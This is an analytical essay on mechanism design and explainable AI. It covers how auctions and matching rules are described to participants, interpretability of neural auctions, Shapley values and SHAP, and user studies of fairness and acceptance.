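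In the second-price auction, the menu made no difference to bidding. Bids were within ten cents of the bidder's value in 37% of rounds with the usual description and 34% with the menu. With the menu, more people thought they would have to pay their own bid, the mistake it was supposed to prevent. Gonczarowski and colleagues suggest that the two descriptions were too similar, since one mostly reverses the order of the other's sentences.

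### Knowing the steps without seeing the point

Deferred acceptance is an algorithm used in many school and medical matching programs. Each applicant applies to their first choice. Every institution provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. A full institution drops someone it was keeping if a higher-priority applicant applies. The process ends when nobody has another application to make.

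Ranking schools honestly is the best strategy for applicants, but this is hard to see from the mechanism's steps. Places remain provisional until the end, so an applicant rejected by a popular first choice has the same chance at their second choice as if they had applied there first. An applicant who doesn't realize this might reasonably fear that trying for the popular school will lose them a place at their second choice.

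In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) gave each of 542 people one of five descriptions. After training, each person ranked four money prizes in ten rounds against three computerised participants, then took a test on whether honest ranking was best and what follows from that.

| Description | Average test score | Honest rankings |
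|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| All the steps, in the usual form | 56% | 56% |
| All the steps, as a menu description | 58% | 50% |
| A textbook-style definition of strategy-proofness, without the steps | 62% | 53% |
| The two-step menu outline, without the details | 71% | 59% |

The people taught the usual steps did learn them, since 76% correctly calculated the outcome of an example at the first attempt in the last training task. Yet they scored only two points higher on the test than people who had learned almost nothing about the mechanism.

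The full menu description did no better. It asks the applicant to imagine that the institutions make offers to everybody else. The applicant can then have a place at any institution that gives them higher priority than the person it would end up with. This makes it quick to explain why applicants should be honest, but the calculation is harder than the usual one, and it is less clear why two applicants never receive the same place.

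The outline worked best because it left out the calculation. Applicants mainly needed to know that their own ranking can't affect what is available to them. But the outline hardly counts as an interpretation, since it fits every strategy-proof mechanism and nobody could use it to check a result. An auditor would need the full steps to do that.

Even the outline had a modest effect on behaviour. Most people who scored above roughly 75–80% on the test ranked honestly in 80–100% of rounds, while those who scored lower did so about half the time. This difference may partly reflect how careful people were, but it suggests that a partial understanding of a mechanism does little to help participants.

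### Auctions that a neural network has learned

All these descriptions start from a rule somebody wrote. Since 2002, computer scientists have also used computers to search for good mechanisms. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025), in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, note that the resulting mechanism can be a "giant inscrutable table of numbers".

The search is worthwhile because few design problems have a neat solution. Roger Myerson found one in 1981 for a seller with a single item who wants as much revenue as possible. The seller converts each bidder's value v into a virtual value:

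r(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f(v) is the density at v. The item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, unless all the virtual values are negative. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so the virtual value is r(v) = 2v − 1, which is negative when v is below 0.5. The best auction in this case is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 0.5, below which the seller refuses to sell. Bids of 0.8 and 0.6 lead to a sale at 0.6, bids of 0.8 and 0.3 to a sale at 0.5, and bids of 0.4 and 0.3 to no sale.

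With several items, the mathematics usually becomes intractable. RegretNet, which researchers presented in 2019, uses a neural network instead. The network takes the bids as input. Its outputs are the probability that each bidder gets each item and the amount that each bidder pays. Training adjusts the weights to minimise a quantity of this form:

loss = −revenue + α · regret + β · other violations

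Regret is the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting. If an honest bidder gains 0.20 and the best possible lie would gain 0.23, that bidder's regret is 0.03. The numbers α and β set how heavily the training penalizes regret and other faults, such as charging bidders more than their items are worth to them. Because the training penalizes regret but doesn't rule it out, bidders may still gain slightly from some lies in the finished auction.

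As with other neural networks, publishing the weights of a network that runs an auction would not reveal the rule it follows. In Myerson's auction, the reserve price is a number, such as 0.5, that anyone can look up. A network might also refuse to sell when bids are low, but this would result from many weights acting together, and none of them need equal the reserve price.

### Looking inside a trained auction

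Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, apply the methods that researchers use on language models to CITransNet, a network for auctions in which bidders and items have known characteristics. Their main example has two bidders and five items. They proceed as follows:

1. They train a second network to rewrite the activity of one layer, 64 numbers for each pair of bidder and item, in terms of 512 features. At most 32 features are active for any pair.
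2. They put the rewritten activity back into the auction to check that it still behaves the same way. Payments change by only about 0.0005 per auction.
3. A language model looks at auctions where a feature is active and others where it isn't. It writes a short description and names an outcome to which the feature seems related, such as the seller's revenue.
4. The language model, in a separate session, uses the description to predict whether the feature is active in new auctions.
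5. They switch the feature off, halve it and double it, and see whether the named outcome moves in the expected direction.

The fourth step is to test the labels, and the results are mediocre. When the model predicted that a feature was active, it was right 63% of the time, and it found 67% of the active cases. Guessing would give about 50% on both measures, and so did using descriptions of other features. The model's positive predictions were all correct for a feature described as active when revenue was high, but its predictions were worse than guessing for one described as active when a bidder gained little.

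In the fifth step, 165 of the 512 features steadily moved their outcome in the expected direction. Of these, 89 affected the share of a bidder's value that the seller takes as payment. Kong and colleagues describe this as causal control over outcomes, but most of the effects are tiny. They list twelve of the strongest features with good descriptions, two for each kind of outcome. Doubling the strongest raises a bidder's gain by about 0.25 standard deviations. Doubling the strongest revenue feature raises revenue by less than 0.02 standard deviations, and only two of the twelve features have an effect above 0.1.

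The analysis is most useful where it connects outcomes with incentives. Kong and colleagues searched again for profitable lies after changing each of the 165 features. Strengthening 26 of them significantly increased regret, and strengthening 17 reduced it. The feature with the largest effect on bidders' gains was among those that increased regret most. Doubling it left bidders with more of the value of their items but raised average regret by 0.033, so an owner who made this obvious adjustment to make the auction more generous would also make lying more profitable.

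Kong and colleagues also compared a network for single-item auctions with Myerson's auction. One feature was nearly inactive when Myerson's rule would leave the item unsold. If one picks a random auction where the rule makes no sale and another where it does, the feature is less active in the first about 96% of the time. They conclude that the network had discovered the reserve price without being given it, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The feature is described as responding to auctions with high revenue, so it would naturally be less active when there should be no sale. Switching it off moved the network's decisions away from Myerson's by only 0.002 on average, which is little evidence that it represents the reserve price.

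In one five-item auction, the network sold almost nothing. The most active features had descriptions such as "no trade" and "payment-heavy", and Kong and colleagues diagnose a failure to trade that designers should fix. But the lack of trade was already clear from the outputs. Neither bidder valued any item above 0.49, so the network may have been right not to sell. With one item and uniformly distributed values, Myerson's optimal auction would also leave the item unsold at such low values. The features don't show whether the network was faulty or was in effect applying a reserve price.

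### Asking a language model for a readable rule

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by searching for mechanisms that people can read. A language model writes short Python code for the central part of an auction, such as the rule for choosing the winner. A program scores the code by simulating thousands of auctions, and the model then tries to improve on earlier versions.

Bidders may gain by lying under the model's code, so a handwritten step corrects it before scoring. In a single-item auction, honesty can be the best strategy only if a winner would still win after raising their bid. If the code breaks this condition, the correction raises the winner's price to the lowest bid above which they would always win. If the winner bid less than that, nobody gets the item. Unlike RegretNet's penalty, this correction guarantees that honesty is best, but it can reduce revenue.

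With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the search began with useless formulas and reached Myerson's virtual value after about 200 attempts. Stronger models produced the formula almost immediately and cited Myerson, so they were presumably reproducing it from their training data.

A second version trains a RegretNet first and rewards code for imitating it. Liu and colleagues tried this on a problem where four bidders share two identical items and there is no seller to keep the payments. The aim is to refund as much as possible without making lying profitable. A rule from the earlier literature refunded 0.49 on average. The model's code refunded 0.58 without a network to imitate and 0.59 with one. RegretNet refunded 0.63, so using readable code instead reduced refunds by about 5%. In an auction with two bidders whose values were related, it reduced revenue by about half a percent.

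The imitation is a surrogate, and as an interpretation of RegretNet it has the weakness that Babic and Cohen criticise in surrogates for credit models. The difference in refunds proves that the code and the network don't always do the same thing. But an organiser can run the code instead of the network, and the code is then the actual rule.

Even short code can be misread. One of the generated functions appears to be an ordinary auction with a reserve price of 0.5, but Liu and colleagues report that its payments differed from those of the standard version after both went through the fixing step. A bidder who read only the function would miss this difference.

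The 2022 statement was therefore already too strong for mechanisms with written rules, because Li and others had studied what participants understand about them, though without calling it interpretation. Learned auctions also undermine the likely reason for the statement, because mechanism design had its own black boxes by 2019. Research on interpreting them is at an early stage. A bidder in a neural auction would most like to know whether an honest bid is safe, and low average regret doesn't guarantee that for any particular bidder.

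## Why the terms reverse between the two fields

The 2022 survey's claim about explanation and justification takes up only a few sentences. In explainable AI, Suryanarayana and colleagues write, the relationship of the two to the algorithm is "reversed" compared with mechanism design. Their descriptions of the two fields come to this:

| | Mechanism design | Explainable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Appeals to accepted norms, which are the foundation of many mechanisms | Defends the decision as a good one, without necessarily describing how the algorithm reached it |
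| Explanation | Gives reasons for the outcome, for example by comparing it with another outcome | Acts as an accurate but understandable stand-in for the model |

In mechanism design, the justification is more closely connected to the algorithm than the explanation is, because it cites norms the designers built the rule on. The reverse is true in explainable AI, where the explanation has to match the model. In rent division, for example, Suryanarayana and colleagues count an appeal to envy-freeness as a justification and a comparison of gains as an explanation. They admit that researchers in mechanism design don't agree on what an explanation is.

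### A taxi fare and a risk score

Babic and colleagues give an example that works in both fields. Alice and Bob want to share a taxi. Alice has a better rating with the company, so the ride would cost $10 for Alice alone and $15 for Bob alone. Together they would pay $20. If Alice calls the taxi and Bob joins, Alice accounts for $10 and Bob for the other $10. If Bob calls it and Alice joins, Bob accounts for $15 and Alice for $5. Averaging the two cases gives Alice a share of (10 + 5) / 2 = $7.50 and Bob a share of (10 + 15) / 2 = $12.50.

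These averages are called Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics. For n people, the share of person i is

Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is what the group S would pay without i, and the second bracket is what i adds by joining. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The sum runs over every group that i could join, including the empty one. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the Spliddit website uses Shapley values to split taxi fares.

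Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the whole fare.
- **Symmetry.** Two people who would add the same amount to any group pay the same.
- **Null player.** Somebody who never adds anything pays nothing.
- **Additivity.** A person's share of two bills combined is the sum of their shares of each.

Nizri, Azaria and Hazon, in *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*, use the axioms to justify particular shares. Their program breaks a problem into parts so simple that the fair answer to each is hard to dispute. Applied to the taxi, their method gives three parts:

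1. A cost of $10 arises whenever Alice rides. Bob adds nothing to it, so Alice pays it all.
2. A cost of $15 arises whenever Bob rides, and Bob pays it all.
3. A discount of $5 applies only if they ride together. Neither can get it without the other, so each receives $2.50.

By additivity, Alice pays 10 − 2.50 = $7.50 and Bob pays 15 − 2.50 = $12.50. Anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept these shares, just as a voter who accepts the Pareto principle, anonymity and neutrality had to accept a tie between a and b. Under the simpler rule of splitting the fare equally, Alice would pay $10, the same as for riding alone, and Bob would get the whole benefit of Alice's rating.

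Suppose a bank's model uses only income and debts, and scores each applicant's risk in points above or below the average. One applicant scores 20. The average score is 10 among applicants with the same income and 15 among those with the same debts. Treating the inputs as the passengers and the score as the fare, SHAP attributes 7.5 points to income and 12.5 to debts. Added to the overall average, which is 0 by definition, these give the applicant's score of 20.

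*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP with three requirements of its own. The contributions assigned to the inputs must add up to the model's output, a missing input must contribute nothing, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. The paper showed that only one method of explaining an output as a sum of contributions meets all three requirements, and that its contributions are the Shapley values.

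An exact calculation needs an average score for every combination of inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million combinations, so Lundberg and Lee estimate the values. One of their methods is a version of LIME that weights the variants with a formula that yields Shapley values. The original LIME uses weights chosen by rule of thumb, so its contributions may not add up to the model's score.

### What the axioms justify

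The arithmetic is the same for the taxi and the loan, but the $7.50 is what Alice should pay, while the 7.5 points for income are supposed to show how a score of 20 came about.

The axioms also have different roles in the two cases. Among passengers, they are norms about how people should treat each other, and it would be unfair to charge Alice more than somebody in exactly the same position. In the bank's model, the axioms apply to features such as income, which aren't owed fairness, so symmetry is a standard for the attribution rather than for the decision. The axioms might therefore justify using SHAP instead of another attribution method, but they can't justify the refusal. Learning that the contributions satisfy all four axioms gives an applicant no reason to think that the bank should count income at all.

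In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) doubt that the axioms help much even in choosing a method. The axioms govern how a method combines the values of different groups of inputs, but someone must first decide what those values are. Of the four axioms, they consider only efficiency essential, because it guarantees that the contributions add up to the number under study.

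Suppose the model uses income and ignores postcodes, but everyone in a postcode has the same income. An applicant again scores 20. The average score in the applicant's postcode is also 20, so by the method used above, income and postcode each get 10 points. Alternatively, the bank could keep the postcode and draw an income at random from all applicants. The average score would then be 0, so income would get all 20 points and the postcode none. Both answers satisfy Shapley's axioms. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP gives 10 and 10, but their usual shortcut, which treats inputs as independent, gives 20 and 0.

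The even split would give a false answer to an applicant who asks which data the model used. Il Idrissi and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which Shapley values divide the variation in a model's output among its inputs. In their example, an input that the model ignores gets 16% of the credit if it has a correlation of 0.8 with one that the model uses.

The contributions also depend on whom the bank compares the applicant with. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes them as relative to a reference output, typically the average prediction for a background group. If the bank used approved applicants as the background group and their average score was −10, the contributions would have to add up to 30 instead of 20. The bank could choose either background group without breaking an axiom.

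The usual output of explainable AI, such as "income contributed 7.5 points", is an attempt at an explanation, which can be better or worse depending on how well it matches the model. Babic and colleagues think instead that SHAP and LIME deliver, at most, normative reasons for a decision. That would make the output closer to justification than to explanation, and the survey's right-hand column would need rewriting. But a normative reason counts in favour of a decision, and "income contributed 7.5 points" doesn't count in favour of refusing anybody.

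### Two likely causes

Suryanarayana and colleagues don't say why the terms reverse. Two causes seem likely. Both build on remarks elsewhere in their survey, but the argument isn't theirs.

One reason is that designers usually start from norms when building a mechanism, while a model is usually judged against norms after it is built. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Ariel Procaccia on economics and computation*, quotes a summary of mechanism design by Leonid Hurwicz and Stanley Reiter, in which "the goal function is the main 'given,' while the mechanism is the unknown". Someone designing a fare-splitting rule can start from the four axioms and derive the formula. If Alice later asks why $7.50 is fair, the designer can cite those same axioms, so the justification also describes where the rule came from. A credit model usually starts from records of past loans. Whether it is acceptable to refuse people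 because of their debts may come up only when a regulator or a refused applicant asks, and the norm the bank then cites will have played little part in building the model.

Machine learning also starts from a goal and searches for a rule, but the goal is of a different kind. A credit model's goal is to predict who will repay, which isn't a norm about how to treat applicants. Some mechanisms also have goals that aren't norms of this kind. Suryanarayana and colleagues divide mechanism design into an axiomatic branch, which looks for rules that satisfy norms, and a Bayesian branch, which looks for rules that maximise a quantity such as expected revenue. Myerson's auction belongs to the Bayesian branch. A bidder who offers $0.40 and loses to a reserve price of $0.50 is unlikely to accept the outcome because the rule was designed to make money for the seller.

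A norm may not describe what the mechanism does, even if the designers started from it. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that a group can follow a norm in every decision and still make decisions that violate it. This can happen with one of their sample norms, under which the group should use unanimity rule if Carl votes and majority rule otherwise. Like a group that follows Black's rule, a group that follows this norm uses neither of the rules it names. Even when Carl votes, the group isn't using unanimity rule, because that rule would also have required unanimity without him.

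The terms probably also reverse because people ask about whatever they can't already see. A mechanism's rule is usually public, and the participants disagree about the outcome. In an example from Nizri and colleagues, two people have a left glove each, a third has a right glove, and a pair is worth $12. The Shapley value gives $8 to the owner of the right glove and $2 to each of the others. The owner of a left glove could follow every step of the calculation and still object to getting a quarter as much as somebody whose glove is also worthless by itself. Repeating the steps wouldn't address that objection, so the answer has to be a justification.

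A refused loan applicant is in the opposite position. The bank's purpose may be obvious, but the rule is hidden, so the applicant first needs to know what happened. Suryanarayana and colleagues nearly make this point when they contrast mechanism design with machine learning. In machine learning, they write, a solution comes from a definite and often complicated algorithm that has to be explained to the user. Mechanism design has no single correct algorithm, so they think its accounts should focus on why the decision is good in its social context and how people's preferences led to it. They also observe that voters and housemates actively take part by reporting their preferences, while the users of an AI system are typically passive. A loan applicant may not even know what data the bank has.

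### Using one definition for both fields

Much of the reversal comes from the definitions. Suryanarayana and colleagues take their notion of justification for mechanism design from Langley, and for explainable AI from Rosenfeld and Richardson, who follow Biran and Cotton. The two definitions differ on whether the norms must have played a part in the decision, which is the same difference the survey describes between the fields.

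The effect is easy to see if we apply both definitions to both examples:

| Definition of justification | Alice's share of the fare | The refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Langley | The cited norms must have guided the split | The cited norms must have guided the refusal |
| Biran and Cotton | The split must be fair, however somebody arrived at it | The refusal must be right, however the model arrived at it |

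The terms reverse only if we read the table diagonally, using Langley's definition for the taxi and Biran and Cotton's for the loan. This choice of definitions is also a little odd, because Langley was writing about AI, not elections or rent.

Suryanarayana and colleagues had a precedent for using Langley's view. Boixel and Endriss sum up their own view as "Justification = Normative Principles + Explanation" and describe it as in line with Langley's. But the "explanation" in this formula is their set of axiom instances, and unlike Langley, they don't require the norms to have guided the decision. In that respect, their definition is closer to Biran and Cotton's.

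### Justifications that ignore the rule

Endriss (2025) describes a program that justifies an election result from axioms. The program doesn't need the voting rule. Similarly, the three-part argument for Alice's $7.50 would be just as good if the taxi driver had guessed the number. Such justifications don't follow the algorithm's steps any more closely than a bank's defence of an opaque model does.

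Suryanarayana and colleagues call several methods "procedure-agnostic", including Boixel and Endriss's, and mention this as a practical feature that makes accounts easier to generate. They don't connect it with their claim about the reversal, although it is probably the best evidence against that claim. If decisions in both voting and lending can be justified without referring to how they were made, then justification has the same relation to the algorithm in both.

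Efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom don't determine how Alice and Bob split the $20 fare, because the two aren't interchangeable and neither is a null player. Charging Alice the whole $20 would satisfy all three. Requiring additivity as well fixes her share at $7.50, but additivity concerns how the shares of different bills relate to each other. As Abramowitz and Mattei point out, people need different information to check different kinds of norm. Alice can check efficiency from one receipt, but no single receipt can show that the driver would split other fares consistently. The driver, who guessed the split, can truthfully say that any method satisfying the axioms would charge Alice $7.50. But it would be false for the driver to say "I always use such a method", because that is a claim about the procedure, and the driver guessed.

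A justification from axioms reveals something about the algorithm when the designers derived the rule from those axioms. If the developers of a fare-splitting tool chose the Shapley value because it satisfies the four axioms, those axioms both justify Alice's share and help to explain it. The survey's description fits this case well, but it doesn't fit an election committee that defends the result with whichever axioms voters are most likely to accept.

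### Explanations that follow the rule

The survey's example of an explanation in mechanism design is also evidence against the reversal. Comparing the smallest gains in two divisions shows the housemates what Spliddit's maximin rule maximised. This describes the algorithm very incompletely, but so does a list of SHAP contributions, and either can be unfaithful.

Elsewhere in the survey, Suryanarayana and colleagues even draw a parallel between the fields. They write that understanding how a mechanism combines people's preferences is akin to understanding how different features contribute to a model's output. The taxi example supports this. If Alice asks how anybody arrived at $7.50, the answer is the average of $10 and $5, and the same arithmetic answers the loan applicant who asks how SHAP arrived at 7.5 points. Both answers explain a calculation, and both would be wrong if the numbers had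 been calculated differently.

The fare rule itself averages $10 and $5, so describing the rule is enough to explain Alice's share. The bank's model didn't average anything; SHAP computed an average afterwards, and the applicant has to rely on it as a substitute for a calculation that nobody can follow. The difference is that the fare rule is readable and the bank's model is opaque, though some mechanisms are opaque and some AI models are readable.

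### Systems that don't fit either column

If the two likely causes are the right ones, what people ask should depend on the system and not on which field built it. The cases below, most of which have come up before, suggest that it does:

| System | Did norms shape the rule? | Can people read the rule? | A likely first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley split of a taxi fare | Yes | Yes | Why is my share fair? |
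| Credit model made of several hundred trees | Hardly | No | How did I get this score? |
| Published points system for loans | Hardly | Yes | Why should a default cost two points? |
| Auction run by a neural network | Partly | No | How will my bid affect what I pay? |
| Language model trained on a constitution | Yes | No | Did it really follow those norms? |

Although the published points system is AI in the broad sense, an applicant would question it much as a housemate questions a division of rent. Bidders in the neural auction, which is a mechanism, face the same difficulty as the bank's customers. Norms only partly shaped the auction's rule, because the training discourages profitable lying but doesn't rule it out.

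The language model is harder to classify. Anthropic trained Claude on documents about its constitution, so the norms came before the finished model, as they do for a mechanism. Someone who cites the constitution to defend an answer is citing something that shaped the model. But the constitution doesn't determine the answer the way four axioms determine a fare, and nobody can read the weights to see whether it influenced that answer. Abramowitz and Mattei point to another overlap between the fields. Developers often train language models on feedback from many people whose values may conflict, and deciding how to combine those values is a mechanism design problem.

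### How far the claim holds

The survey's claim describes well what the two fields have usually worked on. It compares a typical mechanism, which is a public rule derived from axioms, with a typical AI model, which is opaque and trained to predict. One insight in the claim also holds despite the objections, which is that a justification of a mechanism's outcome can cite the norms from which the rule was derived, while this is seldom possible for an ordinary credit model's decision.

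In both fields, an explanation has to match how the decision came about. Whether a justification has to do so depends on whether one sides with Langley or with Biran and Cotton, not on the field. The claim that the terms reverse between the fields is therefore mistaken if it is about explanation and justification themselves.

Some decisions belong to both fields. Suryanarayana and colleagues mention hiring software in which a voting rule is one step of a larger algorithm. Suppose that three models each rank the applicants for a job, and the Borda count combines the rankings. If the terms really swapped, "explanation" would change its meaning when the models finished and the counting began. That change would not help a rejected applicant, who would want to know how the models ranked them, how the count turned those rankings into a rejection, and why an employer should choose people this way.

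## Testing whether an account does its job

The employer would have to check its answers to those three questions in different ways. If it says a gap in the applicant's work history lowered their rank, it can remove the gap and run the models again. If it describes how the Borda count works, anybody can use the description to add up the points and see whether the result matches. If it says choosing people this way is fair, it has to name the norms it relies on, get the facts right and show that the result follows.

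| Kind of account | What has to be true | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The decision came about as described | Change a factor that the account cites and see whether the decision changes |
| Interpretation | The system works as described | Use the description to predict what the system will do in new cases |
| Justification | The outcome follows from norms that the recipient accepts | Check the facts and each step of the argument, and ask the recipient about the norms |

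The last check involves questioning the recipient, but whether they like the outcome is a poor test of the account. A voter may accept the Pareto principle, anonymity and neutrality, follow the argument for a tie between a and b, and still be annoyed that a didn't win. A supporter of the winner may also be satisfied with an argument that makes no sense.

Most user studies measure acceptance by asking people whether a decision is fair or how satisfied they are with it. Acceptance matters in practice because people can refuse to use a mechanism if they resent its outcomes. But *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) points out that people may not perceive a process as fair even when it is fair by some objective standard. People can also perceive a process as fair when it is unfair by that standard.

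### An election between breakfast cereals

Suryanarayana and colleagues tested the reasons from their feature-scoring algorithm on 465 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person played one of 29 voters who had ranked three cereal brands from a distant country. The researchers assigned the person a ranking, showed them how the others had voted, and announced a winner without saying which voting rule had picked it. To give people a stake in the result, they offered a bonus if the person's third choice won, twice as much for the second choice, and four times as much for the first, though the first choice never won.

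About a third of the people received no reasons for the result, another third received up to three reasons from the algorithm, and the rest received three reasons written by other workers. For each case, 15 workers wrote three reasons each, and another 20 picked the ones they found most convincing. All participants who had been shown the result then rated, from 1 to 5, how satisfied they were with the selection mechanism and how strongly they agreed that the winner was the rightful one.

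Both sets of reasons raised the average ratings, closing 13% to 22% of the gap to a perfect score of 5. From an average of 3, for example, that would be a rise of 0.26 to 0.44 points. The reasons helped most when the person's last choice had won. The algorithm's reasons worked about as well as the human ones, but only the algorithm's significantly reduced the share of people who thought another brand should have won.

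The experiment had six cases but only four tables of votes, because two of the tables appeared twice with different winners. If the paper lists the possible rankings in the usual order, which fits everything it reports, one of the repeated tables gave brand B 13 first places and brand C 11. But C beat B head to head by 15 votes to 14, and was also ahead on the other four features. Some people learned that B had won and received the algorithm's accurate explanation that B had the most first places. Others learned that C had won and received the explanation, also accurate, that C did best head to head, had the best Bucklin score and came last on the fewest ballots.

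In both tables, reasons raised acceptance only slightly when the winner was the brand with the most first places, and didn't raise satisfaction. The largest improvements in the experiment came when the other brand won. Suryanarayana and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. Most people know the rule that the candidate with the most first places wins, so they need little persuading when it seems to apply.

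The groups being compared saw the same votes and the same winner, so this is good evidence that reasons can persuade people. But it isn't evidence that the winner deserved to win, because reasons increased acceptance of both B and C for the same votes, and B and C can't both be the only rightful winner.

People may have been right to accept B or C, since each would have won under a respectable voting rule, so their acceptance doesn't show that the reasons misled them. A better test of whether reasons can persuade people to accept a bad result would be to announce a winner that did worse than another brand on every feature. The experiment didn't include such a case. The algorithm would have produced no reasons for that winner, but the human writers probably would have. They gave three reasons even for winners that led on only one feature, and in two of the cases they relied partly on features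 where another brand did better.

Nobody in the experiment received irrelevant or false reasons, so it is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the content of the reasons and how much from receiving any reasons at all. Suryanarayana and colleagues think the content mattered, since the relative success of the two methods varied from case to case. But each combination of the six cases and three groups had only about 26 people, so some of that variation was probably chance.

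### Dividing rent and snacks

Gal and colleagues asked Spliddit users, who had a real interest in the result, about the division of rent in their own homes. According to Suryanarayana and colleagues' survey, Gal and colleagues slightly altered the housemates' reported values to protect their privacy. The users found the maximin division significantly fairer than an arbitrary envy-free one.

The study supports Spliddit's switch to maximin, but it provides less evidence about how to present a division, because the ratings compare two divisions rather than two accounts of the same division.

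Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, varied the information that people received. The 2022 survey lists this as a study of rent division, but the participants were dividing snacks. In 23 groups of two to seven, 71 people used Spliddit to share out items such as crisps, fizzy drinks and chocolate bars, which they got to keep. They rated the fairness of the result on a seven-point scale at three stages:

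1. after learning who got what;
2. after reading how the algorithm worked and seeing a table of everybody's reported values;
3. after a chance to change the allocation, first alone and then as a group.

Some people corrected their guesses after seeing the table. One woman thought she had received too many items, and wondered whether the other person had given her everything because she was a woman. She then saw that the other person had only wanted certain kinds of snack. Others had felt sorry for someone who got an item that they themselves disliked, until they saw how highly that person valued it.

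But the table also made some people think the result was less fair. Some who had received their favourite item had assumed everybody else had too, and then learned that others had done much worse. Lee and colleagues therefore found mixed effects, but the survey reports only that people perceived the result as fair once they saw everyone's preferences and outcomes.

The table gave people true information, and some of them reasonably concluded that the division was less fair than they had thought, so the drop in ratings doesn't mean that the table failed. A designer who judged accounts only by whether they raised the fairness rating would have counted the drop as a fault and might have hidden the table.

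One participant disagreed with the algorithm itself, which maximises the product of everybody's gains. For example, it would rank gains of 90 and 50 (product 4,500) above gains of 60 and 60 (product 3,600). The participant would have preferred a smaller gap, even if it meant smaller gains. He didn't object when he read about the rule, only after he saw its results.

The table also affected whom people blamed. About a dozen participants blamed any unfairness on the people who had entered the values. "If you feel it's unfair, that's your fault," one said. This is partly true, since the algorithm can only use the values it receives. But somebody also chose the rule of maximising the product, and another rule could have given a different result with the same values.

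At the third stage, the participants considered the result fair, although only 22% of the groups had changed anything. Some had tried to improve the allocation and found that they couldn't. In effect, they had tested the algorithm's answer themselves, which is better evidence than being told that no better division exists.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from this control over the outcome, because every group went through the stages in the same order and the third stage also included a conversation in which people explained why they wanted things. The numbers could hinder that conversation. In one group, two people agreed that one would give the other an item, but the group left the allocation unchanged after a third person pointed out that this would greatly lower the giver's total.

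An advantage of the reasons Nizri and colleagues give for Shapley shares, like those for Alice and Bob's taxi fare, is that they follow from axioms. Suryanarayana and colleagues report in their survey that these reasons convinced participants that the allocation was fair. They also cite evidence that people who divide rewards themselves are often generous to someone who contributed nothing, though the Shapley value would give that person nothing. So people may accept a particular allocation without accepting the axioms, and a study could check this by asking about the axioms separately.

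### Advice about shares

An account can also be useful by helping people make decisions. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, tested this with a model that predicted whether a company's share price would rise over the next ten business days. Their accounts, which they call justifications, are closer to explanations because they describe the evidence behind a prediction and don't cite any norms.

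Their program calculates each input's contribution to the prediction by multiplying its coefficient by its value, then compares this with the input's usual contribution to predictions of the same kind. If an input that usually matters a great deal contributed little this time, the program labels it "missing evidence" and mentions it in the text, because a reader might take its absence as a reason for doubt. The program also mentions inputs that counted against the prediction and adds short definitions from Wikipedia.

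The researchers showed predictions for 487 large American companies to 33 people without special investing experience, and asked whether they would buy or avoid each share. Some predictions came with a chart of the most important inputs, some with the text, some with both and some with neither. The participants answered 1,948 questions, and the two who made the most virtual money received a bonus.

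| | Prediction only | With chart | With text | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 24% | 29% | 29% | 32% |
| Agreed with the model | 85% | 82% | 84% | 81% |
| Said the information helped | 46% | 78% | 75% | 84% |
| Average satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Biran and McKeown conclude that the accounts helped people recognise when the model was wrong. People made better choices with an account and agreed with the model slightly less often, so the accounts weren't just making them defer to it more.

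However, even the best result in the table is worse than tossing a coin. The paper's other figures imply that about 79% of the shares went up, so anyone who bought every share would have been right about 79% of the time. Participants bought only about 22% of the shares without an account, and about 31% with both the chart and the text. Since most shares rose, buying more shares would have improved their results even if the accounts had taught them nothing about individual companies.

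The accounts may still have helped people choose between companies. Among people who saw only the prediction, 57% of the shares they bought went up, compared with 68% among those who saw both the chart and the text. But a random selection would have done better than either. The participants can't fairly be blamed for this, since nobody could have known beforehand that the market would rise. An explanation can also be faithful when the prediction it explains is poor. Still, 84% of the second group's answers were that the information had helped, so feeling helped may reveal little about the quality of a decision.

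### Losing a vote

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tried to increase it by showing participants which people had supported or opposed a proposal, and why. The 181 American participants voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and a strong preference for domestic job applicants over foreign ones.

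About half of the participants had previously talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. In both groups, about half could explore a chart of the people interviewed. A language model had used the interviews to predict how strongly each person would support the proposal, and the chart placed them accordingly. Participants could click on a person to read about their life and hear them describe relevant experiences. They had to look at three people with different levels of support, and could then look at others. At the end, every participant learned that the decision had gone against them.

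Among people who hadn't done an interview, the chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, so the average person with the chart trusted the decision more than about three-quarters of those without it did. The chart increased their reported understanding by 0.77 standard deviations. Its effect on their willingness to comply was smaller, at 0.34, and less certain. They seem to have accepted the decisions more readily, but the chart had no clear effect on their opinions about the policies.

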